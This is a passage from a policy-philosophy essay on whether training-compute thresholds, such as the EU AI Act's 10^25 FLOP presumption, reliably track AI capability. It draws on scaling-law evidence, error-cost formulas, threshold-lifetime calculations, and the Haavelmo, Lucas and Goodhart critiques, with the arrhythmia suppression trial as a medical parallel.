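In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge also stresses that scaling depends on many other conditions. He writes that "scaling is not an operation but a regime", which a developer can enter only with a suitable training objective, data with enough learnable detail, an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, a training algorithm that keeps making progress, and infrastructure that can handle the scale. Programming errors can also go unnoticed in small models. For example, a bug may leak a little information about the token the model is supposed to predict. A small model cannot exploit the leak, but a large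 one may, and then fail badly. A curve fitted to small models would not predict this failure.

The statistical evidence for scaling laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. Hooker notes that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. She also doubts that any scaling prediction for earlier architectures would have survived the move to deep neural networks in 2012.

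If the data determine the curve, as Millidge's explanation holds, developers can move the curve by choosing different data. He thinks better data are a large part of why tiny models now outperform massive ones from a few years ago. He adds that nobody still trains language models on general web text in the way that produced the best-known scaling laws. His account gives regulators some reason to expect power laws to continue, but no reason to expect 10^25 FLOP to keep producing the same level of ability.

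### From prediction error to capability

A perfect law relating compute to prediction error would not make the relation between compute and capability lawlike, because the relation between error and capability could still vary. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often combine. The weak scaling hypothesis is that error falls as a power law of compute, and the strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Researchers could refute the weak hypothesis by finding that error had stopped falling. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the strong one, because its supporters do not predict which abilities will appear or when.

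The presumption in Article 51 requires only that models with more compute tend to rank higher overall, not that the strong hypothesis is true. Researchers can test this weaker claim by comparing existing models.

Millidge explains how a language model's error can fall without a matching gain in capability. Early developers trained models on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, although they wanted models that could write code or solve mathematical problems. While the models were weak, learning to predict web pages also made them better at these tasks. A stronger model has already learned the easy parts. It will learn a great deal about celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums before it learns much advanced mathematics, which is rare on the web. Its error continues to fall, but its mathematics improves very slowly.

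Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for successful answers. Millidge says that reinforcement learning still has no widely accepted public scaling law like those for pre-training. This adds to Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training compute.

Compute used after training weakens the relation further. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. Some benefit from extra computation only up to the most they used on any one task in training, while others keep improving well beyond that amount. Two models with the same training compute could therefore perform very differently on a long task if only one can use the extra computation.

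So the fourth premise is true of the compute–capability relation in the traditional sense of "law", even if Millidge is right about compute and error.

### Why a rule needs more than a forecast

A critic can make a better argument by dropping the demand for a law of nature and considering how a rule affects the people it binds. It is reasonable to ask for more assurance before imposing duties for several years than before making a prediction. A forecaster who is wrong can publish a new forecast the next day, but a company that has reorganised its security and hired staff to comply with a rule cannot recover the money when legislators discover that the threshold was wrong. If the threshold was too high, a dangerous model may already have been released.

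Hooker similarly argues that policymakers need precise predictions over a longer period than developers, who mostly use scaling laws to plan the next large training run. She calls this "exactly the type of extrapolation we are currently worst at". One of her examples is the threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By 2024 at least one model had exceeded it by a factor of six, and she saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones.

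*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. At most 12 per cent of the 165 could be among the twenty most capable models, so a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP meant for the most advanced models would by then mostly cover others.

The critic can also object that an unstable proxy is unfair because it leads officials to treat like cases differently. Cohere warns that regulators may apply "disproportionate scrutiny" to models that use a lot of compute but pose no greater risk than others. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose that two developers release equally capable models in the same week, but one uses methods that are two years older.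 If the developer with older methods needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the other needs only an eighth as much, or 2.5 × 10^24. Under the EU presumption, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, only the developer with older methods has the extra duties. The estimate is uncertain, but even with a halving time of 22 months, the slow end of its range, the other developer's model would stay just below the threshold.

Every threshold treats some people unfairly. A speed limit restricts skilled drivers as much as poor ones, and Hooker points out that a compute threshold is harder on models that cover many languages, because each extra language requires more compute. But legislators can foresee these errors and decide whether to accept them or make an exception. When a proxy is unstable, the errors change after the law passes and may affect developers that nobody had in mind.

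The EU's rebuttal and designation procedures only partly remove the unfairness, because the developer with older methods still has to argue its case and comply in the meantime, while its competitor can simply wait.

### What survives

These points justify a weaker third premise, that legislators may project a relation only as far as they have evidence that its background conditions will persist. The conclusion is then that a compute rule is unjustified beyond the range and period this evidence covers. Most of the critics and many defenders of thresholds could accept this. Heim and Koessler, for example, describe compute thresholds as "one tool among many" and call for more research on the trends that should determine when to update them.

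Even on the weaker argument, a threshold cannot be permanent. If the compute needed for a given ability continued to halve every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and about 180 in five. With a halving time of 22 months, the factors would be about 1.5 and 6.6. An annual review might therefore be frequent enough for a rough filter, but a five-year review would be hard to defend on either estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers also be able to replace the measure itself, since a new number would not help if compute stopped tracking capability.

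The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. Scholefield and her co-authors describe a proposed treaty that would ban training any model with more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that number is wrong, the ban could stop harmless research altogether, and developers could get around its purpose by training equally capable models with less compute. A duty to notify a regulator does much less harm when the proxy is wrong, so legislators can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence.

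## Reliability within a bounded domain and period

The bounded-reliability standard requires only that a relation be accurate enough for a particular rule within a stated domain and period. Legislators can therefore accept weaker evidence for a duty to notify than for a ban. Nobody can apply the standard until the rule-maker has stated the rule's purpose, where and when it applies, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

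### What a rule-maker has to state

Laboratories also rely on their instruments within stated limits. A technician may certify that a balance is accurate to within a hundredth of a gram for loads of up to 200 grams, and test it again a year later. The certificate doesn't cover heavier loads or the period after the retest is due. Within those limits, people can rely on the balance without asking whether its accuracy reflects a law of nature.

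For a compute rule, the limits take the form of five statements. The example in the right-hand column is an invented rule meant to cover the twenty most capable models:

| What the rule-maker states | Example |
|---|---|
| The relation | The twenty most capable models nearly all have training compute above the threshold |
| The class of models | General-purpose language models on the EU market, except those distilled from another company's model |
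| The period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| The tolerated error | At most two of the top twenty are below the threshold, and at most thirty other models are above it |
| The signs of failure | A third top-twenty model below the threshold, or a published method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by more than two-thirds |

The tolerated error has two parts because a rule can miss a model it should cover or cover one it should not. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these errors. If 20 of 1,000 models should be covered, a rule that covered none would still classify 98 per cent of the models correctly.

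Both parts are separate from the error in measuring compute, because a provider could count every operation correctly and still have a model that is much stronger or weaker than expected from its compute.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names a relation and a class of models, but no end date, tolerated error or specific sign of failure. The relation may well be reliable enough for the EU's purposes, but nobody can show this until the Commission says how reliable it has to be.

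### Deriving the tolerated error

How much error is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A target is a model of the kind the rule is meant to cover. Let p be the probability that a model with a given amount of compute is a target. Let c_FP be the loss from a false positive, where the rule covers a model that is not a target, and c_FN the loss from a false negative, where the rule misses a target.

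If the rule covers the model, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) · c_FP. If the rule exempts the model, the expected cost is p · c_FN. Covering the model is therefore the better choice when

p · c_FN > (1 − p) · c_FP

The two sides are equal at the cut-off

p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose that missing a target causes a loss of 99, in whatever unit the legislator uses. If a reporting duty causes a loss of 1 when it falls on the wrong model, the cut-off is 1/100, so the duty is justified once the probability that a model is a target passes 1 per cent. If a ban on the wrong model causes a loss of 99, the cut-off is 99/198, or 50 per cent. A duty to carry out thorough safety tests might cause a loss of 11 when misapplied, which would put its cut-off at 11/110, or 10 per cent.

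Because the cut-off for reporting is low, most of the models that a good rule covers may be false positives. If 4 of 100 models are targets, requiring reports on all 100 wastes 96 units on the other models but avoids 396 units of loss from missed targets. A regulator who heard only that the rule was wrong about 96 per cent of the models it covered might abolish it, even though doing so would cause a greater loss.

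The cut-offs also show where thresholds should go. In this table, the share of targets at each level of compute is invented:

| Training compute in FLOP | Share that are targets | Reporting (cut-off 1%) | Testing (cut-off 10%) | Ban (cut-off 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.2% | No | No | No |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 4% | Yes | No | No |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 10^27 | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

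A single relation thus supports three thresholds, each ten times the previous one. Heim and Koessler, who don't use the formula, likewise advise that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, all else equal.

The rules also differ in how stable they need the relation to be. Requiring reports on models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would still make sense if the share of targets among them fell from 4 per cent to just over 1 per cent. The ban would lose its justification if the share among models above 10^27 FLOP fell from 60 per cent to 49. A drifting relation might therefore support a reporting rule for several years but a ban for only a few months.

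### What the costs leave open

The formula's results are only as reliable as its cost estimates, and the cost of a miss is especially hard to estimate for harms that have never happened. An official who wanted to justify a ban could choose a very large figure. Setting the cost of a miss at a million would lower the cut-off for the ban to about 0.01 per cent, which almost any model would meet.

One safeguard is to publish a range of losses and check which rules are justified throughout it. If the loss from a miss could be anywhere from 9 to 999, the cut-off for reporting lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and the cut-off for the ban between 9 and 92 per cent. For models with a 20 per cent chance of being targets, the reporting duty is justified throughout the range. The ban is justified only if the loss from a miss is at least 396, so its supporters would have to defend an estimate at least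 that high.

Using the same loss from a miss for every rule also makes the milder rules look more worthwhile than they are. The loss should be the harm that the rule would have prevented, and a reporting duty prevents less harm than a ban. If reporting prevented only a tenth as much, the loss from a miss would be 9.9 rather than 99, and the cut-off for reporting would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Reporting would then no longer be worthwhile for the models in the table with a 4 per cent chance of being targets, unless officials did something useful with the reports.

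A false positive can also do more harm as the number of models covered grows. A regulator with enough staff to study twenty models thoroughly may do little harm by adding one that turns out to be harmless. With two hundred models on the list, each addition takes attention away from a model that needs it.

### Compute as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only where false positives impose little burden. Heim and Koessler, who see compute as an initial filter, advise regulators to attach less costly and less definitive duties to cruder measures. They would allow some precautions based on compute, such as security against theft, provided that a company can drop them if its model proves safe enough. They make an exception for firm requirements with a threshold so high that only a handful of well-resourced companies have to comply.

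Rules of this type also exist outside AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose. Regulators can use the number of users to identify where a harmful design would affect the most people, although it does not show that a platform is harmful.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Transformer also supports a two-stage system, in which a compute threshold selects models for testing and the test results determine which ones the government restricts. It argues that without the threshold, every new model would need expensive tests that only the largest companies could afford.

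The consequences of errors explain why two stages can work when one would not. Only 4 of the 100 models are targets, far below the ban's cut-off of 50 per cent. Suppose that tests flag three of the targets and wrongly flag two of the other 96 models. Three of the five flagged models, or 60 per cent, are then targets, which is above the cut-off. The tests supply most of the evidence for the ban, and the compute threshold is needed only to select which models to test. But testing cannot find a target that the compute threshold has already excluded.

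Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, go further and argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

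Casper and colleagues give the example of a duty to register a model with the government once its cost or compute passes a threshold. The government would learn much more about the most advanced models. Some companies would do more paperwork than regulators had intended, but Casper and colleagues consider this drawback "practically negligible" beside the large-scale risks of AI.

They are responding to demands for "evidence-based" policy, including an article by seventeen researchers who want risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The two sides are closer than they seem on the consequences of error. The more committal a policy is, the more evidence it needs, so a ban needs strong evidence and a registration duty needs little.

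Casper and colleagues are right about registration, but process rules vary widely in cost. Their list also includes risk assessments by independent third parties, which cost far more than filling in a form. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk also go well beyond paperwork. A legislator therefore has to estimate the cost of each duty and can't defend them all on the grounds that registration is cheap.

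### Fixed-level and relative aims

The rule-maker also has to decide which models to target. A rule with a fixed-level aim targets every model that reaches a certain capability, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A rule with a relative aim targets the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests a relative aim, since it refers to the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler add that if legislators had meant the most advanced models at a particular time, they would have named the date.

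Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) examine this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They ask whether the main goal is to learn from the first models above the threshold "what is coming down the pipeline", or to cover all models at a particular capability level. They favour a relative aim and recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

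Erben and colleagues' main reason is that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability would have to keep falling. A lower threshold would cover the new, efficient models, but also many older models that used the same compute less efficiently. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and rely on other legal tools as capabilities spread to smaller models.

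They propose raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models for the regulator to examine properly, including some from previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest reviewing the threshold every six months, based on how many models it covers, how much capabilities have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Because compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for about twofold growth.

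A fixed-level aim requires the compute needed for the chosen capability to stay roughly the same, while a relative aim requires the models with the most compute to remain the most capable. If every developer adopts a method that makes training three times as efficient, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, but the order of the models does not change. A method that only one developer has can change that order. The rule-maker also has to predict how large the largest training runs will be.

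Technical progress can therefore be a reason to either lower or raise a threshold. Suppose that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP suits both aims today, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. After two years, the right threshold would be 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, for the fixed-level aim and 16 × 10^25, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for the relative aim. These figures differ by a factor of 144, so a threshold halfway between them would suit neither aim.

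Recent disputes follow the same pattern. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In the United States, Anthropic has proposed lowering the usual threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute behind the leading models and could impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His comparison with the largest models matters if the threshold has a relative aim.

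Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

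McCandlish's figures are also evidence against the Joint Research Centre study's proposal, even judged by the study's own aim. Erben and colleagues want to cover the most advanced models, but elsewhere in the study they describe the target as the models with the most compute. The two groups are the same only if the leading developers are about equally efficient. If some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 misses them, and even a regulator with a relative aim has a reason to lower it.

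The study's preference for a relative aim makes most sense for dangers that nobody has seen yet, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models. It makes less sense for known dangers. Once researchers have shown that models at a certain level can help people make weapons, the tenth company to reach that level may need as much scrutiny as the first, even if its model is not among the top twenty. That level may also change, because society can develop defences against a capability that was once dangerous. A legislator concerned about both kinds of danger could set a threshold for each and revise them separately.

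### How long a fixed threshold stays usable

For a fixed-level aim, a short calculation shows how long a threshold can last. Let C₀ be the compute needed for the chosen capability when the rule-maker sets the threshold, and put the threshold at C₀. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. After t years, developers can reach the same capability with

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The threshold is then too high by a factor of C₀ / C(t), which is g^t. Let k be the tolerated drift, which is the largest such factor the rule-maker will accept. The usable period T ends when g^T = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

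T = ln k / ln g

As an illustration, let g = 3 and k = 10. Then T = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. By that time, a developer could reach the chosen capability with a tenth of the compute at which the duties begin. Other values give these periods:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Usable period if k = 3 | Usable period if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
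| 5 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |

Accepting more drift lengthens the period only modestly. At g = 3, doubling k from 10 to 20 adds about seven and a half months. If the rule-maker knows only that g is between 2 and 5, the cautious choice for k = 10 is the shortest period, 1.4 years.

The value of k should depend on how much harm the rule's errors would do. A high k means that the rule may miss many targets before anyone revises it, which is harder to accept if one missed model could do irreversible harm. The risk is more tolerable if regulators can reach those models another way, as the Commission does when it designates a model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that the threshold therefore does not have to be perfect.

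The period starts when researchers collect the evidence, not when the rule takes effect. Bertuzzi noted in April 2026 that the EU threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. With the illustrative g of 3, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen almost 16-fold in that time. A rule with a fixed-level aim and a tolerated drift of 10 would have been out of date before the Commission could enforce it.

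A rule-maker can gain time by starting with a lower threshold. If C₀ is 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, the rule misses no targets for the first 2.1 years at g = 3, though it covers more harmless models at the start. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of roughly this size to account for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. According to estimates they cite, these techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. If later techniques were worth a factor of 5, only a factor of 2 would remain to absorb the yearly fall, and the buffer would last less than eight months. If they were worth a factor of 20, the buffer would be too small from the start.

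The same calculation works for a relative aim if we replace g with the yearly growth in the largest training runs. The threshold then becomes too low over time instead of too high. With fourfold yearly growth and a tolerated drift of a factor of 2, the period is ln 2 / ln 4, or half a year. The six-month review that Erben and colleagues recommend therefore implies a much smaller tolerance than the factor of 10 in the example.

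The formula assumes that the compute needed falls steadily, but Erben and colleagues say that breakthroughs in training methods tend to come suddenly. If g is 3, a single discovery that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds shortens the period by a year. The list of failure signs should therefore include new methods as well as surprising test results.

### Can a regulator draw the bounds to fit?

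A critic could say that this standard is too easy to meet. Any relation looks reliable if its domain is chosen after seeing where it held. A regulator could exclude distilled models if the compute–capability relation fails for them, or say that the period ended in 2026 if the relation fails in 2027.

With few models to study, even an honest regulator runs a real risk of choosing a class of models in which compute only appears reliable. Suppose officials record five yes-or-no facts about each of twenty models, such as whether anyone can download it. They can define a class by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each fact, which gives 3^5, or 243, possible classes. Some of these will contain only three or four models, and compute may rank those perfectly by chance.

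Medical researchers face the same temptation when a drug fails and they look for a group of patients in whom it seemed to work. The usual remedy is to publish the plan before the trial begins. A regulator can publish all five statements before the period starts and judge the rule by them when the period ends. If distilled models turn out not to fit the relation, the regulator may exclude them from the next period, but it has to record a failure for this one.

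The new exclusion also needs evidence from models other than the ones that prompted it. Otherwise a regulator could add an exception every year and never admit that the relation had stopped being useful. The regulator can also guard against this by counting how many capable models the exclusions remove. If they remove half of the twenty most capable models, the relation may be perfectly reliable for the other half and still be a poor basis for the rule.

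### Noticing failure in time

A threshold also affects which errors a regulator sees. Developers have to report only on models above it, so the regulator soon learns about false positives, but these reports don't cover false negatives, which are all below the threshold.

A regulator could still test some of those models, but a small random sample would not reveal much. If 5 of 100 models below the threshold are targets and the regulator tests 10 at random, it has only a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would do better to start with models that score unusually well for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues recommend looking for such outliers to catch companies that under-report their compute. The same search would also show where the relation between compute and performance is becoming less reliable.

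This method requires accurate compute figures, which companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Anyone relying on those estimates could have believed for much of 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 covered models that were in fact below it. To avoid this mistake, a regulator would need compute figures from developers whose models are well below the threshold, which is another use for a light reporting duty.

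People may notice a failure without acting on it. The EU threshold, for example, has stayed the same despite calls to update it. The Institute for Law & AI article warns that legal definitions for emerging technologies have become useless or even counterproductive when governments have been slow to update them.

The regulator can subtract the expected delays from the usable period, T, to work out when to start looking for signs of failure. If T is 2.1 years, and it takes six months to notice a failure and a year to change the threshold, the regulator has to start looking after about seven months. If the delays add up to more than T, it cannot correct a mistake in time, so it should choose a lower threshold at the start or a milder duty.

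Subtracting the delays helps with gradual change but not sudden change. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to weaken slowly. A year later, Heim was one of the researchers who warned in the Joint Research Centre study about sudden breakthroughs. The two views are compatible if breakthroughs take time to spread across the industry. Even then, a single developer with a new method could release a dangerous model before the regulator noticed anything, so a threshold cannot be the only protection against harms of that kind.

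### Why expect next year to resemble this one?

Even a one-year rule assumes that next year's models will resemble this year's in the ways that matter. Someone who prefers the invariance standard could argue that only a law gives a good reason to believe this, and that a shorter period makes the assumption smaller without justifying it.

The most general form of this problem is David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot prove that nature will continue in the same way. His argument applies equally to laws of nature, since our evidence for them also comes from the past. A legislator who accepted his argument would have no basis for any rule, whichever standard the rule had to meet.

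There is evidence that AI development is predictable a year ahead. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the infrastructure for a large model 3 to 12 months before training begins, and that training then takes 2 to 6 months. Many of next year's large models are therefore already in preparation. Companies have bought or reserved the processors for them, and have often tried the methods at a smaller scale. A regulator can ask developers about these plans, but not about the models of 2032, which nobody has planned yet.

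In the same study, Erben and colleagues write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They had not expected developers to shift so much compute to the stages after pre-training, which took about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step. If specialists can miss a change of this size one year ahead, a regulator should treat even a one-year projection as probable rather than certain.

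McCandlish says that better algorithms, and not only more compute, have produced much of the recent gain in capability, and that progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. A regulator who accepted this would use a forecast of g in the formula instead of its past value. If g rose from 3 to 6, the usable period for a tolerated drift of 10 would fall from 2.1 years to about 1.3.

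## Whether a regularity survives being made into a rule

A rule that relies on a forecast about compute and capability can also cause that forecast to fail. Once a law attaches duties to a certain amount of compute, developers have a reason to use less compute, or to use it differently, that they did not have when researchers collected the evidence. Economists ran into this problem long before anyone regulated AI, because governments kept basing policies on statistical relations that then broke down.

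### Haavelmo on autonomy

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain the problem. If we drove it on a flat, dry road and noted its top speed at each position of the accelerator, we would find an accurate relation that we could use to choose our speed. But this relation depends on every working part of the car and could fail as soon as one of them wore out, while the laws of friction and heat would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would survive changes in other parts of the system.

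To define this more exactly, he imagined all the structures that an economy might realistically have, with some measure of how important or credible each group of structures is. He gave no numerical scale, but we can write the idea as a ratio:

autonomy of A = size of ω / size of Ω

Here Ω is the set of all possible structures, and ω is the subset in which relation A holds. How well a relation has held so far depends only on the changes that have happened, whereas its autonomy also depends on changes that could happen. A relation with little autonomy can therefore last for decades if nobody disturbs the things it depends on.

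Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. A factor has potential influence if changing it would change the outcome, and factual influence if it varied enough in the data to affect the outcome. For example, before 2023 there were no legal compute thresholds, so developers' wish to stay below one had no factual influence on their models, and no study of those models could have measured its effect.

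He also warned about quantities that grow together. If compute, the quality of training data and the skill of engineers all rose steadily for ten years, a researcher could predict capability quite well from any one of them. But none of these predictions would show what happens when a law holds compute down while the other two keep rising, because the fit depends on all three continuing to rise together.

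### The Lucas critique

Haavelmo's car does not know that anyone is studying it. People do respond to policy, and Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this the centre of his argument. The relations in an economic model come from people's decisions, and the best decision usually depends on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the relations themselves. Lucas wrote the economy as

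y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

where y(t) is the state of the economy at time t, x(t) stands for policies and other outside influences, and ε(t) for random shocks. The parameters θ describe how people behave, and λ describes the policy rule. Economists who used such models to compare policies had treated θ as fixed. Lucas's point was that θ depends on λ.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits on the assumption that firms expect any credit to be permanent. But a government that wants to fight a recession offers the credit for a short time, so that firms hurry to buy. Suppose that each credit lasts one year. In Lucas's simple model, the true effect of switching the credit on, divided by the standard estimate, is then

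[1 + r + q · (1 − d)] / (r + d)

where r is the yearly cost of capital, d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and q is the probability that the government introduces a credit in a year that follows one without it. With r = 0.14, d = 0.15 and a credit that returns after five years on average, so that q = 0.2, the ratio is 1.31 / 0.29, or about 4.5. The effect is larger because a firm that buys during a temporary credit owns equipment that will be worth more once the credit has gone. Lucas expected a more realistic model, in which firms take longer to adjust, to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

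He accepted that the models of his day forecast well over a few quarters, and thought they would improve, but he denied that this success was evidence about what a new policy would do. He was more hopeful about policies that follow a clear, well-understood rule, because people's responses to those are easier to predict than their responses to surprises. A published threshold with fixed review dates has this advantage over one that officials might change at any time.

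### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem, Goodhart's law, began as a joke. In the early 1970s, central banks started to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" if someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike Lucas's theory.

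In Britain, the breakdown was sudden. In March 1972 a Bank of England paper concluded that its equations for the demand for money were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* later fitted similar equations to data up to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the prediction was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. If the relation had still held, errors that large would have occurred in about one quarter in twenty. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had only two such errors.

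Hacche's main explanation was the Bank's 1971 reform, which removed ceilings on lending and ended an agreement between the large banks on interest rates. These banks then began to compete for large deposits. Goodhart notes in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) that the ceilings and the agreement had previously given them no reason to do so. In Haavelmo's terms, competition for deposits had always had a potential influence on M3, but the old rules had kept its factual influence close to zero.

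So the British case supports Lucas at least as well as Goodhart, because the relation failed after a general change in banking rules, and not simply because officials had made M3 a target. Chance may also have contributed to the wider pattern. If a central bank picks the measure with the best record, part of that record is probably luck, and the measure is likely to do worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. The same caution applies to a regulator who picks compute because it has correlated with capability better than the alternatives.

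People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency, and some measures do remain good after they become targets. It also leaves out Goodhart's point that officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook signs that people are manipulating the figures.

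### Invariance under the regulation

Haavelmo, Lucas and Goodhart all give reasons to ask a question that a past record cannot answer. The relation has to remain accurate enough for the rule's purpose after the rule is in force and people have responded to it. We can call this invariance under the regulation. If P is the proxy and Q the property behind it, the demand is roughly that

Pr(Q | P, with the rule) ≈ Pr(Q | P, without the rule)

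This test applies Woodward's idea of invariance to one change, the introduction of the rule. It is much weaker than the invariance standard, because a relation could fail in many imaginable circumstances and still pass, as long as the regulation does not cause them.

How stable a regularity must be depends on whether the regulator uses the proxy for screening or for control. Suppose that sales of wedding rings predict the number of births a year or two later. A health ministry could use the sales figures to decide how many maternity beds to provide, because this requires only a correlation. But a government could not slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings, because buying a ring does not cause people to have children. Couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

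A correlation is enough for screening only while the people being screened have little reason or ability to change the proxy. If the ministry charged every buyer of a ring for a future maternity bed, sales would fall and the forecast would become useless. Screening rules with burdensome consequences therefore share part of the problem that control rules face. They are safest where the easiest way to lower the proxy also lowers the property it stands for.

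### A proxy that improved while patients died

In one well-documented medical case, doctors acted on a good warning sign to try to prevent what it predicted. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial describes these beats as a risk factor for sudden death, but adds that nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk. Several drugs could suppress the beats. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle whether suppression helped.

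The trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, starting in June 1987, doctors at 27 centres first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which. The randomised patients were therefore people in whom the drugs were known to improve the proxy.

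In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. That is 8.3 per cent against 3.5 per cent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that early too because of excess deaths.

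The evidence before the trial correctly showed that patients with many extra beats died more often than patients with few. But a damaged heart could cause both the beats and the deaths, so comparing different patients did not show what would happen to a patient whose beats a doctor suppressed with a drug. Doctors could still have used the beats to screen for patients who needed closer attention.

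The trial showed that suppressing extra beats with these drugs killed people. It did not prove that the beats are harmless. Giving a drug is not an intervention on the beats in Woodward's sense, because the drug can also affect survival in other ways. Similarly, a legislator can change a proxy only by some particular means, which may have effects of its own.

### Prentice's criteria

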